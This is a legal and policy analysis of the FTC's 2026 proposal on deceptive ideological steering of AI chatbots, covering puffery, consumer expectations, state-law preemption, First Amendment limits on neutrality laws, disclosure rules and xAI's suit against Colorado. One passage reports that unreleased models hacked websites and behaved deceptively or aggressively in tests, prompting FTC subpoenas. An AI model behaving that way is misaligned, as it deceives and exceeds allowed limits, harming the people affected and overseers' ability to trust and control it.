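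According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC thinks steering a model can be deceptive regardless of the company's motive, which might be to comply with a state law, to calm public anger over politically sensitive answers, or to advance its own policy preferences.

Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that hallucinations, false statements that models produce because of technical limits, do not violate Section 5 by themselves, because nobody designed the model to produce them. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) lists two more exclusions, for blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks. A company can still violate Section 5 by overstating how rarely its system makes mistakes.

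The FTC's theory covers a complaint that the Texas definition could not. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as accurate but instructs it in the system prompt to add an argument for one party's trade policy whenever someone asks how tariffs work. Under this theory, the company deceives consumers even if every user gets the same answer, because the product differs from what the company said about it.

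If the same answer came from the preferences of human raters, the company would probably not have steered the chatbot in the FTC's sense. But it could still be liable if it had advertised the chatbot as politically neutral. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for factual claims, and a company whose own tests showed a slant would not have one, whatever caused the slant. A company that never mentions politics in its marketing therefore runs less risk than one that advertises its neutrality.

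### What the advertisements promise

The FTC cites marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as evidence that the industry promises accuracy. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also quotes the slogans "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket".

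The most detailed objection comes from Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he accepts that Section 5 covers AI but argues that the proposal departs from the agency's own Deception Statement at nearly every step.

His first complaint is that most of these phrases are puffery, the legal term for boasts so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers don't take them seriously. Nobody can test whether a chatbot is a "thinking partner". The FTC may still find that an advertisement implies a claim it doesn't state. But under *Kraft v. FTC*, a 1992 appeals court decision, the agency can rely on its own reading only if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence of how consumers understand the words,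 such as surveys or testimony.

Sayyed also objects that the FTC combined slogans from different companies into one promise. Each company is responsible for its own advertisements, and these companies advertise different things. "Safe, accurate, and secure" lists two aims besides accuracy, so Claude users have some warning that Anthropic may limit an answer for safety. The Grok slogan contains no such warning.

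He is right about "thinking partner", but "truth-seeking" is harder to dismiss. Telling a chatbot to state falsehoods would plainly contradict the term, though it is too vague for anyone to measure how well a chatbot lives up to it. If xAI told Grok to give a false unemployment figure, a judge could see the conflict with the slogan without a survey.

The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly involved verifiable claims. DoNotPay advertised that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Evolv Technologies said its scanners could detect weapons. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts those cases, which largely concerned what AI could do, with the new proposal. It is much easier to prove that a scanner misses knives than that a slogan promised freedom from ideology.

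### What users expect

Buyers can have expectations of a product that don't come from its advertising. Someone who buys a thermometer expects it to show the real temperature even if the seller makes no claim about accuracy. The FTC can bring a case over what a company left unsaid. In some of these cases the Deception Statement lets it presume what buyers believe, but in others it has to produce evidence.

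The FTC presumes a good deal about what consumers believe. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the agency's assertion that consumers have "no basis to believe" that AI systems pursue undisclosed ideological objectives. The FTC's main statistic, that users accept AI outputs unchecked more than 90 percent of the time, comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic research. The agency also cites separate Anthropic research showing that people ask Claude for guidance on relationships, personal development and spirituality.

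Sayyed replies that the 90 percent figure shows reliance, not an expectation about how a company trained its model. A person may accept an answer because they expect pure accuracy. They may also trust a model that they expect to balance accuracy with safety, the law and good manners, or they may just be in a hurry.

The proposal acknowledges that AI systems probably pursue several objectives at once, and that this will often match what consumers reasonably expect. The FTC therefore needs a way to tell expected objectives from unexpected ones, but the proposal concedes in a footnote that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw". This is a serious weakness in a document meant to tell companies what the law requires.

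A survey could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers might show 1,000 people a chatbot's real home page and another 1,000 a version without the claims about accuracy, then ask both groups what they think the chatbot tries to do. Suppose 70 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second say it tries to be politically neutral. The accuracy claims would account for only about ten percentage points, which is weak evidence that the company promised neutrality. The 60 percent who expected neutrality without seeing those claims would be better evidence for a case based on omission. If most people in both groups instead said they assume every chatbot has a slant, the FTC's argument would be hard to sustain.

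The agency could also demand the companies' own research. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file reports, and in 2025 it used this power to ask seven chatbot companies about child safety. Sayyed suggests using it again to find out what companies tell consumers, what consumers expect, and whether the suspected steering happens.

The steering also has to be material. The FTC may presume that express claims and claims about central features, such as performance or safety, are material. For other implied claims, the Deception Statement promises "special caution". Sayyed thinks the FTC could perhaps prove that users care about a hidden agenda, but should have to prove it, especially if the agenda affects only a few answers on contested subjects. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets might keep paying for it after learning that its answers on tariffs lean one way.

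### Which hidden aims count

The proposal's main example is a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the company considers "historical injustices". This could describe a chatbot that gives false answers or one that adds unrequested material to accurate answers. If a user asks how many women signed the Declaration of Independence, the first might say four, when the correct answer is none, while the second might answer correctly and add a paragraph on why women had no part in politics.

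The deception theory fits the false answer well. The added paragraph is closer to the tariff example, where the user gets an unrequested argument but perhaps no false statement. To call it deceptive, the FTC would have to show that users expect answers without such additions. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* warns that the agency could punish a company whose model merely included information about slavery. The warning goes too far, since the example concerns distorted facts, but the proposal does little to help companies tell distortion from context.

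Sayyed mentions requests that have no accurate answer, such as advice about a marriage, a persuasive essay or a judgment on a contested historical question. Several answers to each are defensible, so the FTC can't find that a company fell short of the "best" output. The Deception Statement itself disclaims cases over subjective claims, which nobody can prove true or false. Sayyed would restrict the theory to conduct that an investigator can verify, such as whether a chatbot consulted the sources it named or obeyed a limit the company had advertised. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

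These objections narrow the theory but do not defeat it. Most political questions mix facts with values, and a company can hide a falsehood in an answer that is mostly opinion. An essay in favor of tariffs has no correct version, but an invented statistic in it is still false.

#### Examples from one side

The FTC's examples all concern left-leaning slant. They mention equity, historical injustices, avoiding unequal effects on different groups, and "left-wing ideology". None involves a company that trains its model to play down climate change or praise a Republican president. There is also little evidence that any company has done what the FTC fears. Sayyed traces the central factual claim to a single Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks, and points out that the FTC expects advertisers to have better support for their claims.

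The same problem arises with the proposal's exemptions for refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment does not protect and for limits that companies impose for cybersecurity. A user who asks for code and gets an unexplained refusal has had their request frustrated by an undisclosed aim, just like a user who gets an answer shaped by an undisclosed commitment to equity. Sayyed argues that the two cases are alike under the Deception Statement unless consumers expect one and not the other, and the FTC has offered no evidence that they do.

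His own version of the rule is neutral. It would treat an undisclosed aim as deceptive only if the FTC could show a specific expectation and a material departure from it, whatever the aim's politics. Hidden instructions to defend the president and to criticize him would be treated alike. The FTC could adopt this wording without weakening its stated theory, so its silence about conservative slant is hard to justify.

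### When an advertising rule becomes a design rule

Deception law usually leaves a company free to make a bad product as long as it describes the product honestly. The FTC says its proposal works the same way. A company may put other aims ahead of accuracy if it discloses them. According to a summary reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the disclosure must make clear that these aims differ from what consumers requested or would otherwise expect.

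PPC Land explains that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service does not meet the FTC's standard, and neither does a notice that appears once and then disappears into fine print. The further a product departs from users' expectations, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. The FTC wants users themselves to know about the slant, which neither the Texas House committee's version nor the federal purchasing order clearly required.

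Most companies could accept a notice beside the chat box that reads, "On contested political questions, this assistant describes several views." A permanent notice that the chatbot "puts ideology ahead of accuracy" would make it much harder to sell, and a company threatened with that wording would change the chatbot instead. Sayyed therefore wants the FTC to promise that a plain factual description will suffice. Forcing a company to adopt the government's criticism of its product would also raise First Amendment problems.

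Companies train their models toward dozens of aims, including brevity, politeness and caution with medical questions, and users wouldn't read even a plainly written notice that listed them all. A company therefore has to guess which aims its users don't expect, with little help from the proposal, and if it guesses wrong, its product is deceptive. Removing an aim the FTC might object to is safer than disclosing it badly, so a rule about advertising can end up determining how companies design their models.

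Steptoe says this extends deception law from false statements about AI products to how models are designed and optimized. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares it to the FTC's 1978 proposal to limit television advertisements for sugary food during children's programs. The Washington Post mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress reduced its powers. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the 1978 plan would have restricted advertisements, while the new proposal lets a company keep its product and advertising if it adds a sufficiently clear disclosure.

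### Colorado's AI Act and the claim to override state law

Colorado's original AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, prohibited "algorithmic discrimination", the same term that Texas's HB 1709 used. A federal court paused enforcement in April 2026 in a suit by xAI, and in May the legislature repealed and replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189. PPC Land describes the new act as a set of disclosure rules and consumer rights for automated decision-making technology. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

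The FTC objects to both versions of Colorado's law. It argues that Colorado pushes companies to avoid outputs that have a disparate impact, or that would have one if a customer used them in a foreseeable way. A company might then make its outputs less accurate to avoid liability. The FTC accepts that Colorado "materially revised" its law but thinks the new act "poses many of the same concerns".

Suppose a company sells software that predicts which job applicants will stay for at least a year. The software recommends 50 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. Worried about liability, the company adjusts the scores until the rates are 44 and 42 percent, but still advertises its predictions as the most accurate available. If the adjustment made the predictions worse, the company has misled the employers who buy the software. If the original scores reflected flawed data, the adjustment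 may have improved them, in which case the FTC's deception theory would not apply. The FTC applies the same theory to hidden political aims.

The FTC Act has no provision overriding state laws on this subject, so the FTC relies on implied conflict preemption. Under this doctrine, a court sets aside a state law if nobody can obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress intended. The FTC reasons that a state can't require a company to deceive people when federal law forbids it.

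Sayyed finds the flaw in the FTC's own argument about disclosure, since the software company can adjust its scores, tell employers that it does so, and comply with both laws. Disclosure may be inconvenient, but compliance is still possible. Steptoe reaches a similar practical conclusion, that a prominent notice is at least one way to satisfy both governments.

The document's form also weakens the claim. Courts decide whether federal law overrides a state law, and under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) they give limited weight to an agency's opinion on this if the agency did not use formal rulemaking. Since 2024 they have also interpreted statutes like Section 5 without deferring to the agency. To create binding national rules, the FTC would have to follow a slower procedure with advance notice, informal hearings and judicial review.

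The FTC is right that a company that deceives its customers can't defend itself by saying that a state required the underlying change, because, in the FTC's words, "Congress did not provide state-law safe harbors". Sayyed recommends keeping that point and deleting the rest of the FTC's position on state law. Colorado's act would then remain in force, and companies would have to be honest about how they comply with it.

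### The FTC's best reply

Few commenters dispute that chatbots fall under Section 5. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. FDD, a Washington think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as Americans rely on them for more of their information. Even Sayyed agrees that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if a company has designed it to pursue aims materially different from the ones they expect.

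The FTC's best reply to the demand for evidence is that users cannot easily protect themselves. The Deception Statement directs the agency to look closely before acting against products that are cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because customers will stop buying bad ones. Sayyed thinks this describes many chatbots, which people use constantly and compare in public tests. But a person who reads a slanted explanation of tariffs never sees what the same chatbot would have written without the hidden instruction. Public tests can also miss the slant, especially if the instruction concerns a single candidate.

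On the question of what consumers expect, the FTC could rely on a case similar to the thermometer example, such as a chatbot that deliberately gives false figures to help a political party. Hardly anyone expects that, whatever they believe about a chatbot's many aims. The agency can prove such a case without deciding where ordinary safety training ends and ideology begins. It could also cite its record of restraint. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool, and the proposal presents this as a sign that the agency does not want to burden AI companies needlessly.

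This reply succeeds for a small group of cases and fails for much of what the proposal covers. The outcome depends on the company's claims at least as much as on the slant:

| What the company does | What it tells users | Strength of a deception case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders the chatbot to understate job growth under one party | Its answers are accurate | Strong, because the claim is checkable and false |
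| Orders the chatbot to add arguments for one party's trade policy | It is a "thinking partner" | Uncertain without evidence of what users expect |
| Finds a political slant in its own tests and leaves it | The chatbot is politically neutral | Strong, even though nobody steered the chatbot |
| Finds the same slant and leaves it | Nothing about politics | Weak, since the company made no claim and did not design the slant |
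| Has the chatbot give several views on contested questions | A notice beside the chat box explains this | Very weak, because users know |
| Releases a chatbot that sometimes gets figures wrong | Answers may contain mistakes | None |

In the cases in the first two rows, the FTC would also need proof of the hidden order, such as the system prompt, the training instructions or testimony from someone inside the company.

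### After the comment deadline

The comment period on the FTC's July proposal closed on July 31, 2026, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version. In August it released a separate statement on disparate impact, which Free Press sees as a continuation of the same campaign. Section 5 itself has not changed, and companies have only a draft of the FTC's views until the agency finalizes or withdraws the proposal.

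The agency has meanwhile opened a large investigation of AI companies on other grounds. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that an agency can issue before it files a case. Each is more than 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to discuss the investigation, which began in the summer (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

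On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies have received similar demands, and that Anthropic has warned investors of significant costs and possible changes to its models' design.

None of these reports mentions political slant. The marketing documents could still help a case about it, because they would show what each company promised its users. Critics found that evidence missing from the July proposal.

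## Whether the US Constitution allows a neutrality requirement

A law requiring every privately sold chatbot to be politically neutral would probably violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech, so lawyers on both sides argue from cases about newspapers, parades and social media. The case against such a law has four premises:

- Chatbot answers are protected speech, either as the developer's own expression or because users have a right to receive them.
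- Deciding what a chatbot will write is editorial judgment, like an editor's choice of articles.
- Government may not change private speech to balance public debate.
- A neutrality rule depends on what the chatbot writes, and is too vague for a company to follow.

All four concern government as a regulator. It has more freedom when it buys a chatbot for its own use.

### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

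The fullest argument that a chatbot's answers are protected speech is in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the company's lawsuit against Colorado. xAI compares talking to its chatbot, Grok, with talking to a knowledgeable person, and argues that Grok's answers communicate ideas as books and articles do. It adds that speech can be protected even if the speaker has no constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that restricted the delivery of communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign authors had no First Amendment rights, but the law violated the rights of Americans who wanted to read their work.

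The law professor Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a chatbot has no rights of its own and that its developer isn't communicating, because the developer built a system that can produce almost any opinion. Megan Garcia made a similar argument when she sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with fictional characters. She wrote that chatbots "have no intentions in the sense that humans do", as quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

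Garcia's teenage son had killed himself after conversations with the characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller in an earlier case had been able to invoke the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters with video games and social media without explaining how they were alike.

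*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, describes this analysis as cursory. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, points out that Conway added "at this stage", which the company's lawyers could take as an invitation to try again, but the parties settled. Conway's ruling binds no other court, and it would give little help to a state that wants neutral chatbots, because a neutrality law concerns the ideas a chatbot expresses. She let the product-defect claims proceed only where they arose from the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not from the ideas its characters expressed.

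Two other federal trial courts have protected AI-generated political speech, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, cites both in its comments on the FTC's proposal. The speakers in those cases were people who used AI to make political satire, so the rulings support users' rights more than developers'. But users' rights may be enough to defeat a neutrality requirement. If a state forbids companies to sell a Republican chatbot to a Republican who wants one, *Lamont* is a useful precedent even if no one at the company is speaking.

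### Editorial judgment and the fate of HB 20

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that entitled political candidates to a free reply in any newspaper that had criticized them. In *Hurley* (1995), it ruled that Massachusetts courts could not order the organizers of a Boston parade to admit a gay and lesbian group. In both cases, the state was dictating part of the contents of an expressive product that a private party was putting together.

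In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court applied these cases to HB 20, the Texas social media law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had sided with the state, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech". The Supreme Court threw out that decision and an opposite one from the Eleventh Circuit about a similar Florida law.

The reason was procedural. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a whole law instead of blocking it in particular situations, so it had to show that a substantial number of each law's applications were unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered. Both had concentrated on feeds like Facebook's and paid little attention to services such as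 direct messaging.

The Supreme Court has therefore neither upheld HB 20 nor struck it down. But in her majority opinion, Justice Kagan gave the lower courts guidance on the main feeds. She wrote that companies make expressive choices when they remove, rank and label posts under their own standards, even if they carry nearly everything users submit, and that Texas was "not likely to succeed" in enforcing its law against those choices. Five justices supported this part of the opinion, but Justice Alito, writing for himself and two others, dismissed it as nonbinding. The Fifth Circuit returned the case to the trial court in November 2024, and no final ruling appears to have followed.

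Texas's lawyer told the Supreme Court that HB 20 would let a platform remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but would not let it remove only the posts supporting the group. Under an equivalent rule, a chatbot would have to write arguments for Al-Qaeda as readily as arguments against it, or refuse to discuss the group.

*Moody* left open some questions that matter for chatbots. Kagan noted that the opinion did not cover feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behavior, without applying the platform's own standards. In a concurrence, Justice Barrett questioned whether a human being would have made an expressive choice if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and left the tool to work out what was hateful. Judge Conway relied on this passage in the Garcia case.

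A chatbot company has a stronger First Amendment claim than Facebook in one way, because its model composes every answer instead of arranging other people's posts. Its claim is weaker in another, because a chatbot's slant may come from its training text without anyone having chosen it, whereas Facebook's employees write the standards that its algorithms carry out. The reasoning in *Moody* applies well to deliberate choices but poorly to an accidental slant. As evidence of deliberate choices, a company could point to a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which the ACLU compares to the platforms' published standards. A chatbot that only mirrors each user's politics would resemble the feeds in Kagan's footnote.

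xAI claims that every choice it makes in developing Grok is an expressive act. One of its examples supports the claim for some choices. A developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could select training data so that its model names Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, and not Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. Another example undermines the claim. A blogger told four chatbots that he needed gas for his car and that the station was 100 feet away, then asked whether to walk or drive. Only Grok said to drive, and xAI sees "eco-bias" in the others. They more likely overlooked that the car had to be at the pump, and a mistake like that expresses nobody's opinion.

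### Government as referee of the debate

Texas officials were open about the purpose of HB 20. The law's main sponsor accused "West Coast oligarchs" of silencing conservatives, and the governor said that doing so was "about to be illegal in Texas". In *Moody*, the Supreme Court found that this aim could not justify the law even under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass than strict scrutiny but still requires a law to serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Justice Kagan wrote that changing the mix of opinions on private platforms is not such an interest, because it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech.

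She also rejected Texas's description of its goal as preventing "viewpoint discrimination". Courts use that phrase for something governments may not do, she replied, while Texas was using it to stop private companies from deciding what views to convey. "The innocent-sounding phrase does not redeem the prohibited goal," she wrote. Eight months later, Representative Capriglione introduced HB 149, a Texas bill that reused the phrase in a ban on "political viewpoint discrimination".

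The size of the companies does not change the rule. In *Tornillo*, the Court devoted six pages to complaints that a few owners controlled the press, but still ruled for the newspaper. In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1986), it ruled for a utility that California had ordered to mail a consumer group's material with its own newsletter. Government can deal with market power through competition law instead. When Congress made cable companies carry local television stations, the Court eventually upheld the requirement because it was meant to protect the stations from cable operators' market power.

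Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, think a policy against deception fails for the same reason as a balance requirement, even though it avoids the word "balance". The FTC may police advertising, which gets less constitutional protection than other speech, but an answer to a political question is not usually advertising. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because judging the slogan would have required judging the news. When the agency pursued encyclopedia publishers, which also promised impartiality, it did so over their sales practices, not their objectivity.

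This argument is convincing for a slogan such as "truth-seeking", but less so when a company advertises that its chatbot has no political instructions and then gives it some. An investigator can check that claim against the system prompt without judging any of the chatbot's answers.

### Content, viewpoint and vagueness

A neutrality or accuracy rule is content-based because enforcing it requires reading what the chatbot wrote. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that it is also viewpoint-based, even if officials apply it evenly, because it forbids a company to build a chatbot with its own perspective. By the same logic, a law requiring newspapers to be neutral would ban both conservative and progressive newspapers.

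Their argument is close to Justice Kennedy's reasoning in *Rosenberger*, but judges might not accept it, since the rule favors neither party. Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* left room for less strict review of some laws that restrict speech on a subject without taking a side. If a court did apply strict scrutiny, the state would almost certainly lose, because it would have to use the least restrictive means available and could instead publish its own tests of popular chatbots or pay for a neutral one.

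Vagueness is a separate constitutional problem. The guarantee of due process requires a law to make clear what it forbids. Courts demand more precision when the law restricts speech, because people who are unsure what is illegal will also avoid saying things that are legal. xAI argues that terms in Colorado's act, such as "historical discrimination", are too vague. "Neutral" is at least as vague, because a company ordered to be neutral would not know whether its chatbot should write one-sided abortion essays equally well for both sides or put both sides in every essay.

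Lawmakers can fix vagueness with precise wording, but a precise law more obviously compels speech. Suppose a statute required any chatbot that writes a campaign speech for one candidate to write one for each opponent on request. Companies would easily understand the rule, but judges would notice its resemblance to Florida's right-of-reply law.

A government agency can violate the First Amendment by making threats, even if it has no power to punish anyone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices that listed titles it considered objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but the Supreme Court still treated its notices as censorship. The three groups argue that the FTC's policy statement could have the same effect on AI developers, even though it would create no new duties.

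### The best defense of a neutrality law

Telephone companies are common carriers that have to connect everyone's calls, and few people think this violates the companies' freedom of speech. Texas relied on this comparison when it called the largest social media platforms common carriers. The Fifth Circuit agreed that states may forbid discrimination by communications businesses that offer to serve the whole public on the same terms. It also reasoned that platforms differ from newspapers because they post nearly everything without reviewing it first and take no responsibility for its content. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the common-carrier argument in the Florida case, reasoning that government cannot take away a company's rights by labeling it a common carrier. In *Moody*, Justice Thomas wrote that lower courts should keep considering the argument.

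The argument fits chatbots less well than it fits Facebook, because a chatbot writes its own words after its developer has trained it to answer in certain ways, whereas a telephone company delivers the caller's words unchanged. The argument works better when a developer sells businesses access to its model through a programming interface. A campaign, for example, might write its own system prompt and put its own name on the product. Forbidding the developer to refuse such a customer because of its party would interfere much less with what the developer wants to say.

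Supporters of a neutrality law can also argue that a chatbot is a tool. Someone who asks for a campaign speech will deliver it as their own, and no one in the audience will think that OpenAI endorsed the candidate. If a word processor blocked users from typing one candidate's name, its maker would have trouble calling that self-expression. The Supreme Court has allowed states and Congress to make a host accept other people's speech when the host wasn't expressing anything itself. Examples are a shopping center that had to admit students collecting signatures (*PruneYard*, 1980) and law schools that had to admit military recruiters (*Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, 2006).

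But a ghostwriter also produces words for someone else to use, and can still turn down a client's message. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not require a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, even though each site would have been about the couple. The majority in *Moody* also held that a company does not lose its rights just because nobody would mistake a user's opinion for the company's. The tool argument therefore has some merit for the refused campaign speech, but it is not strong. It hardly applies to a one-sided explanation of tariffs, because the user did not ask the chatbot to slant it.

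The precedent most favorable to a neutrality requirement is *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969). The Court upheld rules under the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues. It did so partly because there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Chatbots do not need radio frequencies, and in 1997 the Court declined to extend this reasoning to the Internet.

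The prospects of a law depend on which kind of neutrality it requires:

| Duty | Closest comparison | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal service | Laws that forbid businesses to turn customers away for their race or religion | Probably lawful for accounts and prices, uncertain for the content of answers |
| Equal help | *303 Creative* | Probably unconstitutional, unless a court accepts that the chatbot is only a tool |
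| Equal weight | Florida's right of reply in *Tornillo* | Unconstitutional |
| No opinion | The ban on broadcasters' editorials in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* | Unconstitutional |
| Accuracy | *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which protected a man who lied about winning a medal | Unconstitutional as a general duty, though states can still punish fraud and defamation |

### What a state can make companies disclose

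A state that cannot require neutrality may still be able to require disclosures. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those potential costs. Under *Zauderer*, government can require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their terms if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

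*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of this lenient rule. California had required pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial subject.

Under these cases, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a state could probably require companies to publish a standard summary of a model's technical details, and perhaps its system prompt. The prompt already exists, so publishing it would not make a company take a side or write anything new. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 percent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. The groups contrast such disclosures with the FTC's proposal, which they read as requiring companies to confess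 that they put ideology ahead of accuracy.

A score for political bias is harder to classify because, although the number is a fact, the test behind it depends on a disputed idea of neutrality. The three groups also do not think current AI benchmarks are reliable enough for a disclosure law. Senator Blackburn's draft would therefore raise fewer constitutional problems if it required companies to commission an audit but not to publish the auditor's conclusions.

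Courts have so far treated two California disclosure laws differently. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The ACLU cites the case as one about forcing companies to state opinions on disputed political subjects. A newer law requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a judge refused to block it because xAI's challenge relied on generalizations and hypotheticals, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The case is now in the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief filed there, which argues that the public needs to know how these systems are built.

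A duty to explain every refusal would be harder to defend than a duty to list training sources. HB 20 required platforms to explain each removal, and in *Moody* the Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts to decide whether such duties burden speech too much. A chatbot company would face an added difficulty because a model's account of why it refused may be wrong.

### Why Section 230 may not help

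Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not cover information that the service is responsible for creating, even in part. A user's post on Facebook is someone else's information, but a chatbot's essay usually isn't, because the company's model wrote it. The company could argue that the user supplied the idea, or that the model was only summarizing web pages, and this might work for a quoted passage. During a 2023 oral argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text goes beyond what the statute protects, but the Supreme Court did not decide the question.

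Another part of Section 230 protects a service that restricts access, in good faith, to material it considers objectionable. This provision fits a filter that deletes a post, but a chatbot that declines to write an essay has not restricted access to anything, since the essay doesn't exist.

The First Amendment argument also makes a Section 230 defense harder, because a company that calls its chatbot's answers its own expression cannot easily describe them as somebody else's information. As introduced, the Texas bill deferred to Section 230. That would therefore probably have protected the network that deleted a post about immigration, but given little protection to a company whose chatbot refused to write a speech.

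### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, over the state's original AI Act. The act required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

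xAI argues that this exemption made the act viewpoint discrimination, since Colorado approved of some unequal effects and penalized others. It also argues that complying would have meant retraining Grok to follow the state's ideas about fairness. Grok's own instructions tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated.

The ACLU's distinction between conduct and speech answers much of xAI's argument. Choosing whom to hire is conduct, and a state can forbid discrimination in hiring whether a manager or a model makes the choice. In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the Supreme Court even let a city stop a newspaper from sorting its job advertisements into columns for men and women. xAI's argument is stronger where the act would have applied to ordinary text, such as interview questions that an employer asks Grok to write.

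If a court accepted all of xAI's argument, the ruling would protect its competitors too. A state could not order xAI to make Grok more progressive or Anthropic to make Claude less so. The R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* supports xAI on this and raises similar objections to the president's order on "woke AI". It treats Colorado's law as the more serious constitutional problem because, under the order, the federal government is acting as a buyer.

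The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) describes the government's complaint as an equal protection argument. The department contends that the act pressures companies to adjust their systems by demographic group.

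Three days later a magistrate judge paused the case at the parties' joint request. Weiser may not investigate violations of the act or enforce it until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks a law during a lawsuit. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The pause protects xAI for anything it does up to 14 days after the ruling, and it also covers any replacement act the legislature passed in the same session. Because both sides agreed to these terms, the order is not a finding that the act is unconstitutional.

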